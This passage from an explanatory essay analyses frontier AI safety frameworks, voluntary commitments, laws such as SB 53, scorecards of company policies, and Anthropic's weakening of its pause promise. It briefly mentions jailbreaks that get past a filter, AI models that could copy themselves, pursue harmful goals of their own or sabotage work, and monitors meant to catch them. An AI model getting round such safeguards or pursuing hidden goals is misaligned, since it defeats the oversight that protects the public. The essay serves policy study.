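# Why governance frameworks for frontier AI remain fragile and disputed

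## What are frontier AI safety frameworks, and who has promised what?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models explains how it assesses and limits the severe risks those models could create. "Severe" here means disastrous: Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, wrote in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, for example. Most frameworks concentrate on a few routes to such a disaster, namely help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. They mostly don't cover everyday faults such as wrong or biased answers.

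Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that had proposed such frameworks in 2023. The twelve are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and the smaller firms Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Their documents have different titles, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, but serve the same purpose.

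A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. That threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model, so safety frameworks mostly set rules for systems that nobody has built yet. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, comparing the work to "building the airplane while flying it". It had based its AI safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels, but its top levels described systems that did not yet exist, unlike the pathogens covered by the top biosafety levels.

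### From a test result to a decision

The two main terms in these documents are "capability threshold" and "safeguard". A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, sets one at the point where a model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask of it, restricting who gets access, or protecting the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make the model work, and a thief who copies them can run the model and remove its refusals.

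An if-then commitment ties a threshold to a safeguard. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form as a commitment that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea the year before, saw it as a compromise that gives real protections soon to people who expect dangerous AI soon, while committing people who expect it late or never to little more than some testing.

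For example, suppose a company promises that if a model can guide someone with first-year university biology through making a known pathogen, the company will not release it until outside experts have spent two weeks trying to extract that guidance and failed.

To test whether a model has crossed this threshold, the company recruits forty volunteers with the right background and asks them to plan work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. Half use the model and half use a search engine. Giving novices a laboratory and seeing what they produce would be a more direct test, but nobody can run it responsibly. The company has decided in advance to act if the model group gets 50 percent of the steps right. Someone who gets half the steps right is still far from making a working pathogen, but the company wants a safety margin because a determined user may get more out of the model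 than its testers did.

The model group scores 58 percent and the search group 30 percent, which meets the "if" condition, so the company starts on the "then". It trains the model to refuse, adds a filter that scans each conversation, and brings in the outside experts. On the ninth day, one of them finds a wording that gets past the filter. Under the rule, the company must either repair the filter and start the two weeks again or withhold the model, and both options delay the release.

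Even this simple rule depends on judgements that the harmless organism was a fair stand-in, that 50 percent was the right threshold, and that the testers had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Karnofsky warned that a model that looks safe may prove capable with better prompts, extra training or more tools, and that one that looks dangerous may only have memorised similar problems.

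Real thresholds have changed what companies do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a government-commissioned evidence review, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all added stronger protections to new models that year because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. The companies acted without waiting for proof, which is how a safety margin should work. But they still released the models with the extra protections, so these cases are some evidence that companies will add safeguards and very little evidence about whether they will stop.

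### Company frameworks, pledges to governments, and laws

A company's promise about frontier AI can belong to one of three layers, and the layer largely determines what happens if the company breaks the promise.

Each company writes its own framework, chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and can amend the text. These rules can still set strict limits. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models from "low" to "critical". It could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing one only if it scored "high" or below. When Anthropic (2023) announced its own policy, it said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

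Another layer consists of voluntary commitments to governments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. A government collects these pledges, and several companies sign the same text. Laws are the most recent layer. A law can require a company to have a framework, publish it and follow it, and can set penalties for failing to do so.

- July 2023: Seven companies make eight voluntary commitments at the White House.
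- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promise to publish safety frameworks.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes a Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.
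- June 2026: The White House issues an executive order on frontier AI.
- September 2026: Six companies sign a White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump describes as "morally binding", as reported by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Companies and critics still judge conduct by the 2023 and 2024 pledges, which differ more than their similar names suggest.

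Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to make the White House's voluntary commitments, and eight more companies joined in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments in full. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models in search of flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks with one another and governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, prioritize research on social harms such as bias, and build AI that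 helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Nothing on that list requires a company to hold a model back, and the list contains no thresholds. A company could red-team a model, find the results alarming, publish them and still release the model without breaking its commitments. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any already released. The commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

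The Seoul commitments went much further. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, to explain how they had chosen those thresholds, and to describe how they would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep risks below the thresholds. Firms from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed this if-then commitment, and four more companies had joined by the end of 2025.

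The same text gives signatories several ways to avoid or weaken their commitments. They may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justifies. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging the risks, so a company could satisfy that clause by saying that they take no part. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with "input from trusted actors" such as their home governments.

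Neither pledge came with a penalty. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the 2023 announcement had no enforcement terms. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices and has in the past treated broken public promises as deceptive. A voluntary commitment may therefore carry some legal weight in the United States, if an agency chooses to use it.

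### Four ways to fail

Calling these arrangements fragile means that a commitment can stop constraining a company just when the constraint would matter. The invented biology rule can illustrate the four ways this can happen.

A company can rewrite its own rule, for example by raising a threshold from 50 percent to 75 before it tests its next model. Companies in this field revise their policies often. The version history kept by Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. A revision doesn't necessarily weaken a policy. Anthropic said at the outset that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary", and one of its 2026 changes authorised a body outside its management to request external review of its risk reports. Revisions matter most when they remove a duty that was about to constrain the company. In July 2026 a panel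 of reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at specified danger points. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

A company can also keep the wording of its framework and reinterpret it. If it is under pressure to release a model, it will be tempted to decide that the model doesn't "guide someone through" making a pathogen if the person also needs a textbook. Anthropic came across an ambiguity of this kind in its own policy in 2026. One threshold referred to AI that would compress two years of progress into one, and readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, which could easily happen at different times. Anthropic publicly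 chose the first reading, but a company could just as well settle such a question in private, after seeing the test results.

The company may also break the rule and ship the model on day nine. Such lapses vary widely in seriousness. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, and it judged the risk minimal. More seriously, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recorded that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had still not published a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline.

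Last, a company can technically meet a commitment with a document that requires little. Our imaginary firm could promise "appropriate testing" instead of two weeks of attacks by outside testers, and keep that promise to the letter. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks. Two of the three without them came from Cohere and Naver, both original Seoul signatories. The Seoul text let companies define thresholds by other means, such as estimates of risk, so this does not prove a breach, but it shows how much room the pledge left. Graders for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thought even the fuller recent frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

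An auditor can catch a skipped test but can't enforce a rule that the company has openly deleted. A law that forces companies to follow their frameworks has a similar limit, because it holds them only to what the frameworks require.

### What people disagree about

The frameworks are disputed as well as fragile because people disagree over what they should require, so even a promise kept in full can be contested. Microsoft, for example, describes its thresholds in words and argues that this leaves needed flexibility while the science is young, whereas the Future of Life Institute's graders count missing numbers as a defect. Both positions have some merit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive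 data may leave the public exposed.

People also disagree over who should write the rules. President Trump, announcing the 2026 Joint Commitment, praised the companies' "self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Karnofsky, whose position is somewhere between the two, wanted companies to try if-then commitments voluntarily so that regulators could later adopt versions that had worked in practice.

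That argument holds only if "later" comes. In July 2023 the White House called its voluntary commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both described the new pledge to reporters as "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

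## What do the frameworks require, and why is there no agreed standard?

Lawmakers increasingly agree that frontier AI companies should write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists bills of this kind in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. There is much less agreement on what a framework should contain, and the companies' documents differ widely.

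### What most frameworks share

METR counted how many of the twelve published frameworks contain each of nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the document. All except Naver's describe how the company will protect its model weights from theft. Nine give conditions for halting a release, eight for halting development, and nine specify when or how often the company will test.

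Only seven cover elicitation, which means trying hard to draw out a model's full abilities so that tests do not underestimate them. The other elements depend on elicitation, because if a company tests half-heartedly, its models will seem to stay below the thresholds and the stronger safeguards will never come into force.

Companies that watch for the same danger may also measure it against different baselines. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, while Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose a new model helps novices about as much as another model that anyone can already download. The new model could cross OpenAI's threshold, since neither model existed in 2021, but it might not cross Meta's, since a novice could use the other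 model instead.

METR's count shows whether an element is present, but not how much it demands.

### Scoring the documents

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure what the frameworks require. They listed 65 things that a thorough framework would contain, based largely on how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking manage risk, and scored all twelve frameworks on each one.

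The 65 criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the final score. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis covers how it decides how much risk is acceptable and turns that into measurable thresholds. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One criterion is whether the company describes the most harm it would accept. Meta scored 75 because it lists specific outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50 because it sets a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but no equivalent limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10 for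 referring to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. A related criterion is whether the company also states how probable such harm may be, and no company scored above 10.

The researchers averaged the scores within each group, giving more weight to the criteria they considered more important, and then averaged the four group scores. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent in the four groups, which averages to 34 percent overall.

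| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
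| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score was 18 percent. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

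The companies received some of their lowest marks for arrangements that would let someone challenge their leaders. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. The median was also zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The companies also scored poorly on the substance of risk management. None scored above 10 percent on looking for kinds of danger it had not already listed, or on setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse. The median for measures against loss of control was 6 percent.

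The low scores may reflect how young the field is. Airlines and nuclear operators learned from decades of accidents, whereas AI companies are writing rules for abilities that perhaps no model has yet. Stelling and colleagues accept this, calling their criteria an aspirational benchmark and saying that low scores may be natural at this stage. Anthropic's score of 34 percent doesn't measure how safe its models are compared with an airliner.

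But the youth of the field explains some of the low scores much better than others. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. It would score 75 percent in governance, against a median of 20, but only 39 percent in risk analysis, against a median of 17. Nobody yet has a good method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so poor risk analysis is partly a scientific problem. Banks, however, have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and AI companies could appoint them without any new science.

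The 54 percent figure warrants caution, partly because companies outside the five leading developers gave the best answer on 16 of the 65 criteria. A company that is unlikely to build a very dangerous model can easily promise to handle one strictly.

The scores also measure what companies publish rather than what they do. A company earns marks for defining a threshold even if it sets the threshold far too high, and none for careful work it keeps private. This helps explain why Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers things like safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

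The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to June 2026. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. This is nearly the same order as SaferAI's, but it is not independent confirmation, because the panel used SaferAI's categories and some of its evidence. The reviewers did choose their own grades and how to weight each category.

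The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, had no published framework. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had promised one at the Seoul summit, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed the summit's commitments.

### Predicting a decision from the text

One way to judge a rule is by whether an outsider who knew all the test results could predict what the company would do, and in many cases they couldn't.

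Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. The document gives no figure for how much is sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, judges this based on the model's abilities, the evidence for the safeguards, and what other developers have already released. The company's top leadership can then accept or reject the group's recommendation. Whether a model has reached "High" also depends partly on "holistic judgment", so two people with the same test results could reach different answers.

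xAI's framework is vaguer still. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". "May" leaves the company free to do nothing, and "temporarily" could mean an hour or a year. "Unjustifiable" implies that some serious risks would be justified, without any indication of which.

Google DeepMind uses safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. In version 2.0 of its framework, it said that a safety case "will be updated" through further attacks on the model and new analysis of threats, but in version 3.0, from September 2025, it said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Under the new wording, the discovery of a new way to misuse a released Google model would not necessarily lead to a revised safety case.

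Companies can write predictable rules when they want to. Naver, for example, promises to test its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, so anyone can work out the latest date for the next test. But this schedule doesn't specify what Naver will do about a bad result.

There is a good case for some vagueness. No company can list in advance all the evidence that might matter, and a rigid rule could force it to release a dangerous model that happened to pass, or to withhold a harmless one because of a faulty test. Discretion can also allow a company to be more cautious. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

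How much vagueness is acceptable therefore depends on what the frameworks are for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between helping a company learn to manage risk and allowing outsiders to hold it to account. Flexible wording helps with learning because the company can change course without breaking its commitments, but it is a serious weakness for accountability because nobody can show that the company has done anything wrong. Stelling and colleagues conclude that existing frameworks are better suited to learning, even though lawmakers now rely on them for accountability.

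### Capability thresholds or risk limits

Most leading companies build their frameworks on capability thresholds. SaferAI wants them to start with a risk limit, which states how much harm the company will accept and at what probability. Its example is a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

The two can give different answers. In the invented biology rule from the previous section, the company acts once novices get half the steps of a laboratory task right. This says nothing about how many people would try to make a weapon or how many of them would succeed. A rough estimate of the extra risk would be:

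added attacks per year = attempts per year × share of people who get past the safeguards × increase in their chance of success

Suppose that 20 people a year try to carry out an attack, that one in ten can get past the model's safeguards, and that the model raises their chance of success from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The model then adds 20 × 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.018 attacks a year, or about one every 56 years. If the company's limit is one a century, it can't release the model. But if only 10 people a year try, the figure falls to 0.009, or about one every 111 years, and the company can release it.

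The main objection to risk limits is that all these numbers are made up. Nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack, and a company under pressure to release could choose a convenient guess. A capability threshold at least refers to something testers can observe, and it leaves the room for judgement that Microsoft wants.

Those who favour risk limits can reply that every company makes these guesses anyway. When a company decides that a set of safeguards is good enough, it accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes the number down. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit would let others question that choice and notice any later weakening. I think the calculation above is also useful because it shows which guess matters most. Here the decision depended on the number of attempts, which a company could discuss with intelligence agencies.

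As a compromise, some companies have put numbers on capabilities instead of on harm, but this is also difficult. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "historical rates". OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement still has a number. A model meets it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. The acceleration would be well under way before anyone could confirm this, so OpenAI adds an earlier but unquantified warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

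In the passages that METR reproduces, the EU's new Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, and allows them to add risk estimates. California's new law, SB 53, requires a company to describe how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds. A company can meet either requirement without stating how much risk it accepts.

### How much evidence a safeguard needs

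Without a risk limit, it is hard to say how good a safeguard has to be. In the example with 20 attempts a year and a limit of one added attack a century, the safeguards could let through no more than one person in 18. A company with no limit can't calculate that figure, so whether its safeguards are good enough is a matter of opinion.

OpenAI sets out three arguments that a company might make about malicious users. It could argue that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before they do much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. The first argument needs evidence that skilled attackers have tried and failed to get past the model's refusals, the second that the monitors work quickly enough, and the third that the vetting keeps the wrong people out. OpenAI says it will choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, but the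 framework does not include those levels. OpenAI describes its list of possible tests as illustrative.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework required that attackers with realistic resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly help them cause a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues would prefer a measurable target, such as a success rate below 1 percent for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), but they found no company that had one.

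Such a target would be easier to check, but it could also mislead. The success rate depends on who the attackers are and how long they have, and a single effective jailbreak that spreads online could invalidate last month's result. The target would be much more useful if the company also had to repeat the test and let outsiders run it. Only OpenAI and G42 describe any outside verification of their safeguards against misuse, and both leave themselves free to skip it.

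The companies are more precise about computer security. Amazon names the encryption standards it uses, and Google DeepMind refers to a set of security levels from RAND, a US research organisation. The best score for protecting models from theft was 74 percent, compared with 40 percent for preventing misuse. Security teams could borrow existing standards, but nobody had written equivalent ones for chatbots that might help with a weapon. This suggests that companies will use suitable outside standards when they exist, at least where those standards also protect the companies' own property.

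Evidence is most limited for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI lists arguments that might show such a model to be safe, for example that it cannot carry out tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that people and other AI systems would catch it misbehaving. OpenAI does not say what test results would establish these claims. Google DeepMind writes that it is "actively researching approaches" for its most worrying level of this risk. Both companies are honest about the state of the science, but outsiders cannot tell whether either will be ready in time.

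### Which harms count

The companies' lists of dangers overlap but differ. In METR's comparison, Meta covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while NVIDIA included large-scale unlawful discrimination. Cohere focused on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. It left out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it found the studies on them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

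Cohere's reasoning illustrates how companies that cover only the dangers they can study well may leave out some of the worst ones. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its main list to a list of research topics, explaining that nobody can fully study the risk without classified information. It still promised to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model could meaningfully help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

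The opposite complaint is that the frameworks concentrate on catastrophes and miss harms people already suffer. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" as out of touch with actual risks, including deaths. A defender of narrow frameworks could answer that companies have other policies for everyday harms, and that a framework covering every harm would not prioritise catastrophes.

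OpenAI has changed which risks its framework covers. The first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Version 2, from April 2025, removed persuasion.

OpenAI had adopted five tests for the dangers it would track. There must be a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not already cause with older tools, and it must be either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit, but did not go through the five tests one by one. It said many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products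 for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

Part of this argument is strong. A test before release can show that a model writes persuasive messages, but the damage depends on who sends them, to whom and how often, so a company may learn more by watching for coordinated campaigns after release. But the severity test almost rules out persuasion in advance, because a manipulated election has no obvious death toll or repair bill. The change also matters in practice, because the old framework could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model, while monitoring can lead it to ban a user.

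By May 2026, OpenAI also had its compliance framework, which brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation". OpenAI lists it as one of four categories of systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and mentions influence operations and election interference. The other three categories each have three tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities, but harmful manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

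So OpenAI now recognises the danger of manipulation in one document but omits it from the other, and neither states how manipulative a model would have to be before the company withheld it. This is hard to reconcile with the EU Code, which asks for measurable tiers for each risk a company identifies. However, the published document is only a summary of what OpenAI prepares under the Code, and the full version may contain more.

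The two documents also set different thresholds for how large a disaster has to be. The compliance framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That financial threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework. Not every developer made the same decision as OpenAI on persuasion, either. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published five months later, includes harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds.

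### Who should write the standards?

SB 53 leaves most of these questions to the companies. The law does not specify the standards or methods that a framework must contain, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explains.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, sees the lack of an agreed standard as arguably a strength. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Ball argues the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. The frameworks offer some support for this view. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" risk levels after less than two years because they had played no practical part in its work. If those levels had been written into law, companies might still have to report on them.

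Parts of even SB 53, which prescribes little, may become outdated. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of a "frontier" model, which is based on the computing power used in training.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She argues instead that "a system built on self-authored rules will converge on the weakest rules". A company with strict rules risks falling behind competitors with looser ones, so every company has a reason to relax its rules. She thinks outside auditors would not solve this, because a company can still write a standard that is easy to pass.

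The evidence for convergence is mixed. Stelling and colleagues could compare old and new versions of two frameworks, Google DeepMind's and xAI's, and found that both had become less specific in several places. xAI, for example, had replaced "would" with "may" in several promises. But companies also copy good ideas from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that its written reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's five tests for deciding which dangers to track. Gallagher's prediction fits best where a promise could prevent a company from releasing a model, as with the promises to pause that the leading developers have weakened. Paperwork and procedures, by contrast, have often become more detailed.

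The lack of standards also bothers people who otherwise disagree about regulation. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that nothing in the law ensures companies' commitments are good enough. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes a trade group analyst who called the bill "a compliance minefield without clear standards". ARI fears companies will get away with too little, while the analyst fears they will be punished without knowing what was expected of them. Clearer standards could help with both problems, although the two groups would probably want very different ones.

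Ball and Gallagher are closer than they first appear. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, should certify developers who choose to take part, and that those developers should receive some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Gallagher thinks he is probably right that policymakers should not write the technical details, and she also wants expert bodies under government supervision, modelled on the organisation that sets American accounting rules. The main difference is that Ball would make certification optional, whereas Gallagher wants minimum standards that companies cannot write for themselves.

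## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

In its first safety framework, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if the right safeguards were not ready. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 and gave competition as the main reason. A simple game shows why competition makes such a promise hard to keep.

### Two companies, one choice

Suppose companies A and B have each built a model whose safeguards are not ready. Each must choose whether to hold its model back or go ahead, without knowing what the other will do. In the invented scores below, a higher score means a better result for the company, counting both its profits and its wish to avoid a disaster.

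| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A goes ahead | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B holds back, A scores 3 by holding back too and 4 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A scores 1 by holding back and 2 by going ahead. A therefore does better by going ahead, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both go ahead and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

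A promise by one company doesn't solve the problem. If company A binds itself to hold back in all circumstances, company B can score 4 by going ahead, which leaves A with 1, its worst result. A is safer promising to hold back only if B does. If both companies make that promise, and each can check that the other is keeping it, neither can get ahead by breaking it and both can wait.

The game leaves out several effects that could favor caution. A company that releases a dangerous model may damage its reputation, lose some of its staff and lose a few lawsuits, while a bank or hospital may pay more for a model it can trust. Suppose these effects take x points off the score for going ahead. If B holds back, A scores 4 − x by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A scores 2 − x by going ahead and 1 by holding back. In both cases, holding back is better for A once x is more than 1.

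Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that these effects are strong. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Although this is his own account of his company's influence, the mechanism is plausible, at least for practices that rivals can adopt easily, but a pause of several months would be much harder for them to adopt.

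### The promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted safeguards into AI safety levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards for that level were not ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause. The promise put little burden on Anthropic at the time, because the policy dealt mainly with future, more powerful versions of Claude and did not change how anyone used the existing ones.

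Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic gave the example of a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, which Anthropic's own AI could help prevent.

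Version 2.0, from October 2024, made this exception much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. This could easily happen in an ordinary competitive market. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate the risk.

The same version loosened several other rules, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists in its changelog. The maximum gap between full rounds of testing went from three months to six. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would now lead to more tests instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

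Anthropic had reasons for each change. It had found, for instance, that the three-month limit led its teams to test often rather than well. But all the changes gave the company more discretion.

Two small revisions followed in 2025. In March, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required Anthropic to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get help through a jailbreak that anyone could use. This may well be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect, when the broader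 requirement was about to apply.

Through all of this, the central promise remained in the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

### The February 2026 rewrite

By early 2026, Anthropic was close to one of its thresholds. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

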